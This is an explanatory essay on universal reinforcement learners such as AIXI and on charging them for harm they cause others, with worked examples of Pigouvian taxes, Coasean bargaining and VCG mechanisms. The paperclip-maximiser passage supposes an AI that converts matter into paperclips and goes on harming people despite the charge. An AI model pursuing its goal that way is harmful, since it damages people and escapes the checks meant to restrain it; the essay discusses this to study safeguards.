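# Universal Learning Agents and Cost Constraints: Can an Agent That Learns Any World Be Made to Respect the Harm It Does to Others?

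## Universal agents and the externality question

A universal agent is an idealised decision-maker designed to learn to act well in any world whose rules a computer program could reproduce. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the best-known one, AIXI, as a learner with no adjustable parameters that assumes only that its surroundings follow some computable probability law. AIXI maximises a reward, a number it receives at every step. If its actions harm someone and the harm does not affect its reward, nothing in AIXI's definition gives it a reason to avoid them.

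In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit to others that the acting agent does not take into account. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, interpret much of the AI safety literature as being about externalities. They see the powerful machine that pursues a narrow goal and ruins everything around it as often similar to pollution and overfishing, where someone gains privately and pays too little for the damage. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had already connected AI safety to externalities in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, using the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and so will probably knock over a vase in its path. They treated avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. More recently,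 the economist Gabor Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models companies that give computing capacity to AI agents whose actions may impose costs on other companies.

### A factory on a river

Suppose an agent runs a factory on a river. At each step it chooses clean or dirty production. Clean production earns 0.5, dirty production earns 0.8, and the dirty discharge kills fish that people downstream live on. The agent's only reward is the factory's earnings.

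*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) takes a smoking factory as the standard example and traces the usual analysis to Arthur Pigou, who compared the factory's private product with its social product. In the river example, a dirty step brings a private gain of 0.3. If the dead fish were worth 0.5 to the people downstream, the step causes a net loss of 0.2; if they were worth 0.1, it brings a net gain of 0.2. Coase drew attention to the second possibility. Protecting the fishers harms the factory, so in his view the task is to avoid the more serious of the two harms. Essential Scholars (2023) puts that passage at the start of a textbook chapter about a paper mill on a river where people also fish and kayak. Coase's argument implies that an externality is not automatically something to abolish, and somebody has to decide whether the factory may pay to keep polluting or must stop.

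Formally, the factory example is a loop. At step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t=(o_t,r_t)$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. For the factory, $o_t$ might include the water temperature and a fish count, while $r_t$ is the step's earnings. The history $h_{<t}=a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ records all actions and percepts before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ chooses the next action based on the history, possibly at random. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of the next percept based on the history and the current action.

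Both rules use the whole history, whereas most of machine learning assumes for simplicity that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) drops this assumption. The assumption can fail in a river, where metal that settled in the mud during dirty production ten years ago can poison this year's spawn while today's sensors show clear water.

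The agent's aim is value, the expected discounted sum of future rewards under a given policy in a given environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write it as

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, gives later rewards less weight, which keeps the infinite sum finite. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ rescales the sum to between 0 and 1, so a factory that always runs dirty has value 0.8 and one that always runs clean has value 0.5.

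Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent plans. With $\gamma=0.99$, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight, and everything more than a thousand steps away carries about 0.00004 of it. Even if the discharge ruined the factory's own water supply more than a thousand steps from now, the agent's value would hardly change.

As long as the fish have no effect on earnings, the best policy is to run dirty forever. Better knowledge of the river does not change this. The agent may observe the fish count falling and predict the week it reaches zero, but the count is part of the observation $o_t$, and value adds up only the rewards $r_t$.

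Once the fish stock drops below the level at which it can breed, no amount of clean production brings it back. This is a trap, a situation in which no later action can restore what was lost. Hutter's example, about the simplest possible, has two worlds and two actions. The first action fixes the reward forever, at 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The worlds differ only in which action is right, so an agent that does not know which world it is in has to guess. Video games, for years the standard test of learning programs, have no such traps because, as Leike points out, a player who loses can start the same game again. In the river trap, the fishers lose their living for good, but the factory's reward may never fall.

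Instead of guessing, the agent could ask a mentor to act in its place. A mentor is a trusted policy, human or machine, such as an engineer who has run this factory for thirty years without wiping out the fish in the river. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give their agent a mentor so that it can explore safely.

### The universal mixture

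The agent does not know which river it has. Take two candidates. In the sturdy river, dirty production leaves the next fish count healthy with probability 0.9; in the fragile river, with probability 0.3. A Bayesian agent gives each candidate a prior weight, its share of belief before any data, and predicts with the weighted average

$$\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\;\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t},a_t).$$

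After each percept, the agent multiplies each environment's weight by the percept's probability under that environment and divides by the percept's probability under the whole mixture. Suppose the two rivers start with weights of 0.5 each. If the agent runs dirty and sees a healthy count, the sturdy river's weight rises to 0.75. A second healthy count after another dirty step raises it to 0.9.

A universal mixture does the same with an infinite list of candidates, all the semicomputable environments. An environment is semicomputable if some program can approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below. The list includes programs that may get stuck and never produce the next percept, so their probabilities can add up to less than one. Equal weights are impossible on an infinite list, so the mixture instead gives more weight to simpler environments. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov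 complexity, $K(\nu)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $\nu$. For example, a very short program can produce a string of a million ones, but producing a typical random string takes a program about as long as the string.

The weight of an environment is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so each additional bit of description halves it. The rule "the fish die out once total discharge passes a hundred tonnes" can be written as a short program. A rule that adds arbitrary exceptions and needs twenty more bits starts with about a millionth of that weight. The powers of two come from Ray Solomonoff, who founded this theory of prediction and imagined feeding fair coin flips to a general-purpose computer as its program. The flips produce a particular program of length $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$.

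Changing the computer or programming language shifts each complexity by at most a constant. Hutter counts this among the unimportant details. But a shift in the exponent multiplies the weight, and the factor can be enormous if the language is contrived enough.

### AIXI, term by term

AIXI plans with the universal mixture as if it were the true environment. In the form that Ng and colleagues use, with a look-ahead of $m$ further steps, it chooses

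$$a_t^{*}=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{e_{t+m}}\Big[\sum_{j=t}^{t+m}r_j\Big]\sum_{\rho\in\mathcal{M}}2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(e_{1:t+m}\mid a_{1:t+m}).$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- $\rho(e_{1:t+m}\mid a_{1:t+m})$ is the probability that environment $\rho$ gives to an entire run of percepts, past and imagined, when the agent takes the listed actions. An environment that fitted the past badly gets a small number here, so learning needs no separate step.
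- $2^{-K(\rho)}$ is that environment's prior weight, and the sum over $\mathcal{M}$, the class of all semicomputable environments, turns the separate probabilities into the mixture's.
- The square bracket holds the total reward along the imagined stretch of future. A discounted version puts the factors $\gamma^{\,j-t}$ inside it.
- The alternating sums and maxima do the planning. Each sum averages over the percepts that might follow an action, and each maximum picks the best reply to what has happened by then.
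- $\arg\max_{a_t}$ returns the action that begins the best such plan. The agent takes it, receives a real percept and does the whole calculation again.

On the river, the agent compares the clean option with the dirty one by considering every combination of earnings and fish counts that might follow, and its own best response to each. No program can do this calculation exactly.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal only on average. Averaged over all computable environments with these weights, no agent earns more reward than AIXI, but another agent may well do better in a particular environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* also constructs a different universal agent, which uses a mixture over direct predictions of future reward instead of a mixture over environments.

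### What the mixture learns

Call the true environment $\mu$ and its prior weight $w$. The mixture is a sum in which $w\mu$ is one term and no term is negative, so the mixture gives every history at least $w$ times its true probability. The logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the mixture's can therefore never exceed $\ln(1/w)$, however long the history grows. On average this logarithm is also a running total of the mixture's prediction errors, one non-negative amount per step, and each amount is at least as large as the squared error at that step. An endless series of errors thus has to fit under a fixed ceiling:

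$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{e}\big(\mu(e\mid h_{<t},a_t)-\xi(e\mid h_{<t},a_t)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

That can only happen if the errors shrink towards zero. Suppose the river's rules fit into 100 bits, which is far too few for a real river. The ceiling is then $100\ln 2$, about 69, and the expected squared error can exceed 0.01 on at most 6,931 steps. The bound limits the number of such steps but not when they occur, so the mixture can still predict badly if the river starts behaving in a new way in its fortieth year.

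Meulemans and colleagues restate a stronger, classic theorem. If the mixture gives the true environment positive weight, then under any policy its forecast of the entire future converges to the true distribution with probability one. Leike derives from this that the agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value.

All of this applies only to the history the agent actually lives through. Suppose the factory always runs clean, and the sturdy and the fragile river respond to clean production in exactly the same way. Every percept multiplies both weights by the same number, so the odds between the two rivers stay at fifty-fifty for as long as the factory operates. The agent may predict the effects of clean production perfectly while its forecast for dirty production remains as much a guess as on the first day. Hutter noted that for AIXI's choices to converge to the best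 ones, its predictions would have to become right for the alternative actions too, and the theorem does not cover those. An agent can avoid a better policy forever because it wrongly thinks the policy is worse, and so never gathers the evidence that would correct it. The factory could find out which river it has by running dirty, but if the river is fragile, doing so may spring the trap.

The condition that the truth has positive weight can fail when the environment contains another AIXI. Leike considers the condition weak when the class holds every computable environment, because current physical theories are computable and nothing suggests that the universe is not. But AIXI itself lies outside that class. If a second AIXI runs a factory upstream, then, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, the first one faces an environment to which its mixture gives no weight, and its predictions need not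 converge. This exception matters for externalities because they arise where several agents share a world. Wider classes that contain such agents exist, though building them takes special mathematical tools.

### Adding a cost

We can represent the harm to the fishers separately by adding a cost $c_t$ between 0 and 1 to each percept, so that $e_t=(o_t,r_t,c_t)$. For the factory, $c_t$ could be the share of the fish stock that the discharge killed during the step. The environment now assigns probabilities to costs as well as to observations and rewards, and the history records the costs. The convergence argument doesn't depend on what a percept contains, so under the same assumption, the agent also comes to predict the costs of the actions it actually takes.

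Asking whether an agent can respect a cost assumes that someone has supplied a signal that measures the harm accurately, which is difficult to do. Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could list every "vase" in advance. They also showed how a crude general measure fails. If the cost is the distance between the world's present and initial states, the agent will resist changes it did not cause. On the river, it would have a reason to stop the spring flood.

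A designer can use such a signal to make different demands of the agent. A charge reduces the agent's reward for the harm it does, but the factory can accept the lower reward and go on. A budget limits expected or long-run average cost. A lifetime limit requires that total cost never exceed a ceiling, with probability one or close to it.

Can we guarantee that an agent that starts ignorant of its world, but can learn any computable one, will meet such a demand, and from what point on? The starting point depends heavily on the demand. Suppose the factory incurs a cost of 1 per step for its first 1,000 steps while it learns about the river, and causes no harm after that. Its long-run average cost is zero, which satisfies any budget on that average, but it would have broken a lifetime limit of 500 at step 501. To stay within that limit, the agent has to act well while its beliefs about the river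 still come mostly from the prior weights.

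## Charging each agent for the harm it does to others

Charging an agent for the harm it does requires a way to measure that harm. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) surveyed safety research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of tasks. They described a proposal to reduce an agent's reward according to its impact on the world, but wrote that how to measure that impact "remains a major open question". Ng and colleagues offer a partial answer by measuring an agent's harm as how much better everyone else could have done if the agent's wishes had carried no weight.

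### Pigou's tax and Coase's bargain

Economists already had two ways to make a polluter take the damage into account. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou described someone who is paid to serve one person and harms others, who cannot force him to compensate them. Coase reports that a common remedy is a tax equal to the damage in money terms. On the river, where a dirty step brings the factory an extra 0.3, a tax of 0.5 per dirty step would make it switch to clean production, but a tax of 0.1 would not. Whoever sets the tax therefore has to know what the fish are worth and have the power to collect it.

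Coase argued that the two sides could settle the matter themselves. In his example, a rancher's third steer destroys $3 worth of a neighbour's crops. If the rancher is liable, he pays $3 in damages for keeping the steer. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer gone, and the rancher gives up that money by keeping it. Keeping the steer costs him $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size. This works only if bargaining is free, an assumption Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Tradable pollution permits, which Ng and colleagues also simulate, grew out of the same idea.

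### The VCG charge

The fishers know what the fish are worth to them. But if the factory's tax depends on their answer, they have a reason to exaggerate. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which takes its name from three economists, removes that reason by making people pay for the effect of what they report. Each agent $i$ reports a value $v_i(a)$ for every possible outcome $a$. The mechanism chooses the outcome $a^*$ with the highest total value. Write $S_{-i}(a)$ for the total value of outcome $a$ to everyone except agent $i$. The charge for agent $i$ is then

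$$p_i=\max_b S_{-i}(b)-S_{-i}(a^*).$$

The first term is the highest total the others could get if the mechanism chose for them alone. The second is the total they actually get. An agent whose report does not change the outcome pays nothing.

Suppose the factory reports 0.8 for dirty production and 0.5 for clean, and the fishers report 0 for dirty production and the value of their fish for clean.

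| Worth of the fish | Total if dirty | Total if clean | Outcome | Factory pays | Fishers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | dirty | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | clean | 0 | 0.3 |

In the second row, the fishers pay 0.3 to keep their river clean, because clean production costs the factory 0.3. The rule treats harm as running in both directions, as Coase did. All payments go to the mechanism, so in the first row the fishers lose their fish and get nothing in return.

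Ng and colleagues meet the same oddity when a seller owns something that a buyer wants. If the seller values it more, no trade takes place, yet the standard rule makes the seller pay the buyer's full valuation to keep its own property. The rule ignores prior rights, which is also why it treats the river as if nobody had a claim to clean water. Ng and colleagues fix this with a different payment rule, under which nobody pays unless the good changes hands, but the new rule runs a deficit when a trade happens. If the buyer values the good at 10 and the seller at 6, the buyer pays 6 and the seller receives 10, leaving the mechanism 4 short.

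The rule discourages exaggeration. Suppose the fish are worth 0.1 to the fishers, but they claim 0.5. The river stays clean, but they pay 0.3 for something worth 0.1 to them. Or suppose the fish are worth 0.5 and the factory inflates its value for dirty production to 1.2. It then pollutes, earns 0.8, pays 0.5 and keeps 0.3. If it had told the truth, it would have produced cleanly, paid nothing and kept 0.5.

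Used as a measure of impact, the charge also gives no agent a reason to stop the spring flood, because the flood's damage appears in both terms of the formula and cancels out. A side effect that everyone likes incurs no charge either. However, the charge covers only harm that someone reports. Ng and colleagues let a common resource take part as an "agent" that has no actions and whose reward depends on how much the others consume. The fish stock could be such an agent, but someone would have to write its reward function.

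### The protocol

The VCG charge was designed for a single choice, whereas the factory faces an endless series of them, and this year's discharge affects next year's fish. Ng and colleagues therefore run the mechanism at every step, in an environment that may depend on the whole history, as it may for AIXI. A joint action lists one action for each agent, and a joint percept gives each agent its own observation and reward. Step $t$ goes as follows:

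1. Each agent $i$ submits a valuation function $v_{t,i}$, which assigns a number to every joint action.
2. The mechanism picks the joint action $a_t^*$ with the largest total, $\sum_i v_{t,i}(a)$.
3. The environment produces a joint percept, with probabilities that depend on the history and on $a_t^*$. Agent $i$ receives its reward $r_{t,i}$.
4. The mechanism applies the VCG formula to the valuations from this step and charges agent $i$ the amount $p_{t,i}$. The agent's utility for the step is $r_{t,i}-p_{t,i}$.

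The mechanism, rather than the agents, takes every action. For example, the factory states how much it would like to run dirty, and the mechanism operates the valve. The agents can use different learning algorithms and plan over different time horizons. With only one agent, there is nobody else to harm, so the charge is always zero and the protocol reduces to the ordinary problem that AIXI addresses.

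### What an agent should report

What number should the factory submit for dirty production? Its earnings from this step are too little, since the choice also affects later earnings and later charges. Ng and colleagues define an agent's true valuation as its expected reward from now on minus the charges it expects from the next step on:

$$v_{t,i}(a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{m_i}r_{k,i}-\sum_{k=t+1}^{m_i}p_{k,i}\;\Big|\;h_{<t},\,a_t=a\Big].$$

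Here $m_i$ is the last step that agent $i$ looks ahead to. The expectation assumes that after step $t$ the mechanism keeps choosing joint actions from everyone's true valuations. The definition omits the current charge because the mechanism computes it from the reports. Valuations can be computed backward from the last step, so the definition isn't circular. At that step, a valuation is just an expected reward. These valuations determine the last joint action and the last charges, which in turn determine the valuations one step earlier.

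The paper's own example uses a different factory, which makes one unit of a product per step. Each unit spoils within the step, and there is raw material for only two units. Agent $A_1$ values a unit at 100, $A_2$ at 80 and $A_3$ at 60. The first two are already at the factory and want one unit each, while $A_3$ arrives for the second step. The only decision is who gets each unit.

Start with the second step. If $A_1$ took the first unit, $A_2$ outbids $A_3$ for the second and pays 60. If $A_2$ took the first, $A_1$ outbids $A_3$ and also pays 60. If the first unit went to the absent $A_3$, it spoiled, and now $A_1$ outbids $A_2$ and pays 80. Subtracting these charges gives the valuations for the first step:

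| First unit goes to | $A_1$'s valuation | $A_2$'s valuation | $A_3$'s valuation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | 100 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 0 | 120 |
| $A_2$ | 100 − 60 = 40 | 80 | 0 | 120 |
| $A_3$ | 100 − 80 = 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The top two options tie, so the mechanism picks one at random. If it picks $A_1$, the others, who could have had 80, now have 20, so $A_1$ pays 60 and keeps 40. $A_2$ pays nothing at this step, then gets its unit at the second step for 60 and keeps 20. If the mechanism picks $A_2$ first, $A_2$ pays 100 − 40 = 60 and keeps 20, while $A_1$ waits, pays 60 at the second step and keeps 40. The final utilities are 40, 20 and 0 in both cases. Each buyer pays 60, the amount $A_3$ would have gained from that buyer's unit.

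Simpler valuations fail in this example. If the agents report expected rewards without subtracting future charges, $A_1$ reports 100 and $A_2$ reports 80 whichever of them goes first. Waiting appears to harm nobody, so whoever goes first pays nothing. $A_2$ can then break the tie by claiming 81 for going first, and it ends up with 80 instead of 20. The result can be worse if each agent assumes that it will get the option it prefers at the next step. All three options for the first unit then have the same total, and the random choice may give the unit to $A_3$, which is absent. In that case, the agents' consumption is worth only 100 when 180 was possible.

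### Two guarantees

With the full valuation, honesty pays. Corollary 7 in the paper states that if all the other agents submit their true valuations, an agent does best to submit its own. The proof is short. Let agent $i$ submit anything it likes, and let $\tilde a$ be the joint action that the mechanism then picks. The agent's expected utility from this step on is its true valuation of $\tilde a$ minus the current charge, and writing out the charge gives

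$$v_{t,i}(\tilde a)-p_{t,i}=\sum_{j}v_{t,j}(\tilde a)-\max_b\sum_{j\neq i}v_{t,j}(b).$$

The last term contains only the other agents' valuations, so agent $i$ cannot change it. It can only try to maximize the first term, everyone's total. A truthful report does that, because the mechanism picks the joint action with the largest total. The argument holds at the last step, then at the one before it, and so on back to the present. For agents that plan over an endless future, Ng and colleagues instead use the standard result that a plan is a best reply if no change at a single step improves it.

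This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single VCG choice, where telling the truth is best whatever the others report. In the repeated protocol, an agent's true valuation assumes that the others will be truthful later. If they aren't, the agent has miscalculated its future charges.

An agent's expected utility from taking part is never negative if no agent's valuation is ever negative (Corollary 8). Let $b^*$ be the joint action that is best for the agents other than $i$. The mechanism's choice has a total valuation at least as large as that of $b^*$. The total for $b^*$ is the others' best result plus agent $i$'s own valuation, which is at least zero. So the right-hand side of the equation is at least zero when everyone is truthful. If rewards are never negative, working backwards from the last step shows that valuations are never negative either.

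The paper describes this as agents never being worse off by participating, but the comparison is with a utility of zero, which may be a bad result. When the fish are worth 0.1, the fishers get no fish, pay no charge and have a utility of 0. They could have described the same facts as a utility of −0.1 under dirty production and 0 under clean production. The mechanism would have made the same choice and imposed the same charges, but the fishers' utility would have been −0.1 and the corollary would not have applied.

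A mechanism in which agents pay each other does not necessarily compensate the people who suffer the harm. According to *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026), no payment rule in the VCG family guarantees that payments in and out sum to zero, but other mechanisms do. Ng and colleagues adapt one of these, the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism, in which agents pay each other and an agent that reports truthfully gets a fixed expected utility whatever the others report. That fixed amount is what the agent would earn under the plan with the highest total. If that plan is to run dirty, the fishers are guaranteed only what they would earn without fish.

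### The paperclip argument

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which converts all available matter into them. Ng and colleagues argue that social costs would help prevent this. They expect each additional paperclip to bring the machine less reward, as long as it cannot tamper with its reward signal. The other agents would value stopping it more as production increasingly threatened them. At some point, stopping would have a higher total value than continuing, and the mechanism would choose to stop.

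A numerical example shows that the argument fails. Suppose continuing production is worth 1,000 to the machine and stopping it is worth 100 to each of three other people. The total value is 1,000 for continuing and 300 for stopping, so production continues. The machine pays 300 and keeps 700, and the three people get nothing, even though everyone told the truth and the mechanism worked as designed. Production would stop only if its value to the machine fell below 300 or if more than ten such people were affected.

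The authors acknowledge that their argument needs a roughly level playing field. If one superintelligent agent's welfare outweighs everyone else's, charging it for social cost will not stop it from harming others. They suggest extra controls, such as partial lotteries, to counter the tendency of winners to keep winning, and they present the charge as a complement to safety measures inside each agent.

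It is also unclear what would keep the protocol fair among agents. It subtracts charges directly from rewards, so it treats them as being in the same unit. A designer who multiplies a machine's reward by ten makes all its valuations ten times larger, and the machine can still report them honestly. The protocol doesn't limit agents with a budget, whereas a buyer in a human market eventually runs out of money.

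Short horizons can also put some agents at a disadvantage. In another of the paper's examples, an agent stands at the entrance to a tunnel with treasure at the far end, 100 steps away. If it can see only 50 steps ahead, it values entering the tunnel at 0. Likewise, if the paperclips will ruin the three others in 100 steps and those three look only 50 steps ahead, they now value stopping the machine at 0. By the time they start to object, the damage may be irreparable. Ng and colleagues also cite a theorem, set out by the economist Paul Milgrom, about groups whose members have different discount factors. If the group's policy is efficient, meaning that no other policy would help one member without hurting another, the most patient member ends up as the "dictator" whose preferences decide the policy.

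Both corollaries consider one agent changing its report while the others stay honest, but a group can gain by misreporting together. If the three people each claim that stopping is worth 1,001, production stops, and none of them pays because the other two claims would have been enough to stop it. Two machines that would each gain only 10 from the harm can likewise each claim 1,001. The harm then goes ahead, the three people lose 300 in total, and neither machine pays anything.

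### Who makes the agent pay?

The discussion so far has assumed that every agent accepts the mechanism and lets it choose the agent's actions. Ng and colleagues call this a key limitation. They see no fundamental way to enforce the mechanism on powerful AI agents outside platforms built for the purpose, and say it would not work on AGI "in the wild". Pigou's definition of the problem included the lack of enforceable compensation. The VCG charge puts a price on the harm but does not provide a way to enforce compensation.

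Corollary 8 does not give the factory a reason to join, because a utility above zero inside the protocol can still be less than the factory earns outside it. A factory that pollutes freely earns 0.8 per step. Inside the protocol, it keeps 0.7 if the fish are worth 0.1, and 0.5 if they are worth 0.5.

People can resist a charge even when it would leave all of them better off. In a textbook example from artint.info's *Social Impact*, each of 100 people chooses whether to drive or walk. Driving gives the driver a benefit of 10 but does 1 unit of harm to everyone, including the driver. Walking gives a benefit of 1 and harms nobody. Each person therefore gains 9 from their own choice to drive and only 1 from walking, whatever the others do, but if everyone drives, each ends up at −90. A VCG tax of 99, equal to the harm each driver does to the other 99 people, would make them all walk, but it is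 difficult to persuade them to adopt it because they still want to drive. The textbook adds that someone has to price harm that falls far away or far in the future, and that the price depends on a society's values.

A platform could make payment a condition of entry. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), classifies markets for AI agents by whether people design them deliberately or they simply emerge, and by whether they are sealed off from the human economy or open to it. The researchers think the world is heading for a vast agent economy that emerges by accident and is wide open. In such an economy, an agent might well avoid one platform's charges by doing business elsewhere. The paper also cites preliminary evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users, so people with weaker assistants may be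 at a disadvantage.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests more modest charges for agent markets. An agent that adds data to a shared store could pay a fee based on how closely the entry resembles existing ones, because near-duplicates make searching harder for everyone. The paper also considers tiny taxes on transactions between agents, modelled on financial transaction taxes, and taxes on accumulating too much computing power. These charges are closer to Pigou's tax than to VCG because the platform sets the price, and so has to know roughly how much harm the agents' actions do.

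Enforcement alone would not make the VCG guarantees hold. The proof of Corollary 7 requires the mechanism to find the best joint action exactly, but ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions to compare. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) describes tests of VCG charges on a simulated market whose allocation method sometimes missed the best solution. In these tests, one agent at a time misreported its values while the others stayed truthful. With 90 agents and the market at full capacity, each of the ten runs had at least one misreport that left the agent better off than telling the truth. The inexact allocation caused this, since the payment formula was the standard one throughout.

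Real agents may also fail to do what is best for them. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested agents built on large language models in a sealed-bid VCG auction, where bidding one's true value is the best strategy. Whether they bid truthfully depended on the model.

Ng and colleagues reply to the enforcement problem that an ideal mechanism is still worth studying as a benchmark for more practical ones, such as mechanisms that recommend choices without imposing them and payments that steer agents without taking over their actions. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) has the related aim of using incentives to recover the best total welfare when the designer cannot control the environment directly and has to infer what the agents want. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also treats VCG as the right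 target to approximate, but does not claim that VCG's guarantee carries over to language-model agents.

That is a fair defence, since a platform that charges the factory 0.05 for killing fish worth 0.1 can at least tell that its fee is half what it should be. But the benchmark is only useful if somebody can calculate it, and the true valuation assumes that every agent fully knows the environment and the mechanism. Ng and colleagues themselves call this assumption extreme. A universal agent starts without that knowledge, so its first valuations are guesses based on its prior weights. Because each agent's charge depends on what the others report, the fishers' guesses about the river help determine what the factory pays.

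## Whether learning agents end up paying the right charge

If the fishers guess wrong about the river, the factory pays the wrong charge. Suppose a dirty step costs the fishers 0.1 in a sturdy river and 0.5 in a fragile one, and they are 90 per cent sure that theirs is sturdy. They report an expected loss of 0.14. Dirty production brings the factory an extra 0.3, so the factory goes ahead and pays the 0.14. If the river is fragile, the factory has paid 0.36 too little, and the step should not have happened because the fishers lost more than the factory gained.

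The opposite mistake can last forever. If the fishers are 90 per cent sure that a sturdy river is fragile, they report a loss of 0.46. The mechanism then keeps production clean, so they never learn that the river is sturdy, and they keep paying 0.3 per step to avoid a loss of 0.1.

Ng and colleagues suggest that each agent use two mixtures, one to predict the environment and one to predict the charges, and simulate possible futures with both. In repeated games, agents that learn this way and always choose their best response come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. This requires each agent to give positive weight to the strategies the others use, which AIXI agents cannot do for one another. Even then, the charges can be wrong, because the agents can settle into an equilibrium where they all bid low.

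### Learning what each outcome is worth

*VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) describes a mechanism that learns the agents' values. One example is a cloud-computing provider whose customers find out what a level of service is worth only by using it. In each round, the mechanism chooses an outcome and sets the charges, and each agent then reports the reward it received, which includes random noise. The mechanism receives results only for the outcome it chose, which is called bandit feedback after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine.

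Ordinary bandit algorithms mostly choose the options that look best, and their regret (the shortfall against always choosing the best option) typically grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. But to calculate an agent's VCG charge, a mechanism must also estimate how well the others would have done without that agent, and the best outcome for them may be one it would otherwise rarely choose. To set the charge for dirty production, it must estimate what clean production is worth to the fishers, so it has to choose clean production some of the time.

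Here is a rough calculation of what that costs. Suppose the mechanism explores for $N$ rounds, each of which costs about the same. The resulting estimates are off by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and that error affects the charges in all the later rounds. The total loss is therefore roughly

$$N+\frac{T}{\sqrt{N}},$$

which is smallest when $N$ is of order $T^{2/3}$. Kandasamy and colleagues prove that no algorithm can beat this rate on every problem, even if all the agents are truthful. They measure three shortfalls against a VCG mechanism that knows the true values: the loss of total welfare multiplied by the number of agents, the agents' combined loss, and the mechanism's own loss. At least one of them must grow like $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, whereas $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

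The algorithm, VCG-Learn, reaches this rate by alternating free exploration with rounds in which it charges. With two options, its first cycle tries both for free and then charges for one round. By the hundredth cycle, it charges for 16 rounds after trying both options. On the river, it would therefore keep ordering dirty production from time to time, forever, and the factory would pay nothing for those rounds. The analysis assumes that each agent's values stay the same in every round, so it doesn't cover the case where one of these experiments kills the fish for good.

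In the rounds with charges, the designer has to decide whether to use estimates that favour the mechanism or the agents. Suppose the fish are worth 0.1, and the mechanism's estimates of the fishers' value for each kind of production are accurate to within 0.05. The correct charge for dirty production is 0.1. VCG-Learn charges the factory 0.2 if it uses the estimates that favour the mechanism, and 0 if it uses those that favour the agents. With a slightly wider margin of error, the second charge becomes negative, and the mechanism pays the factory to pollute.

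Truthfulness is also harder to secure than in a single VCG choice, because an agent reports after every round instead of once, and the mechanism has no independent way to check its reports. An agent can accept early losses to distort the estimates and profit later. VCG-Learn limits the total gain from any such strategy to order $T^{2/3}$, so the average gain per round shrinks towards zero. Kandasamy and colleagues call this asymptotic truthfulness.

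The limit on what an agent can gain by lying can still be large. With two options, noise of about 0.1 in the rewards and a million rounds, the formula allows an average gain of up to 0.048 per round, almost half the value of the fish when that value is 0.1. This is an upper bound, and an agent may not find a lie that gains it that much. An agent that already knows its own values can submit them once at the start, and then it never gains by lying.

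These guarantees hold whatever the other agents do, but only if VCG-Learn ignores all the data from the rounds with charges. A second version uses all the data, and it had lower regret when Kandasamy and colleagues simulated ten agents competing for one item over 3,000 rounds. However, its truthfulness guarantee requires the other agents to report in a way that does not change over time.

### Learning charges when actions have lasting effects

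Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, study a world where today's action affects tomorrow's options. It is a Markov decision process (MDP), an environment with a state, such as the size of the fish stock, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The mechanism takes all the actions for a fixed number of steps, called an episode, and then the world returns to its starting state. The charge for agent $i$ over an episode is

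$$p_i=V^{\pi_{-i}}(R_{-i})-V^{\pi_*}(R_{-i}).$$

Here $R_{-i}$ is the total reward of everyone except agent $i$, and $V^{\pi}(R_{-i})$ is the amount of it they can expect in one episode under policy $\pi$. The policy $\pi_*$ is best for the whole group, and $\pi_{-i}$ is best for the group without agent $i$. The mechanism never runs $\pi_{-i}$, so trial and error alone would not reveal its value. Lyu and colleagues solve this as follows:

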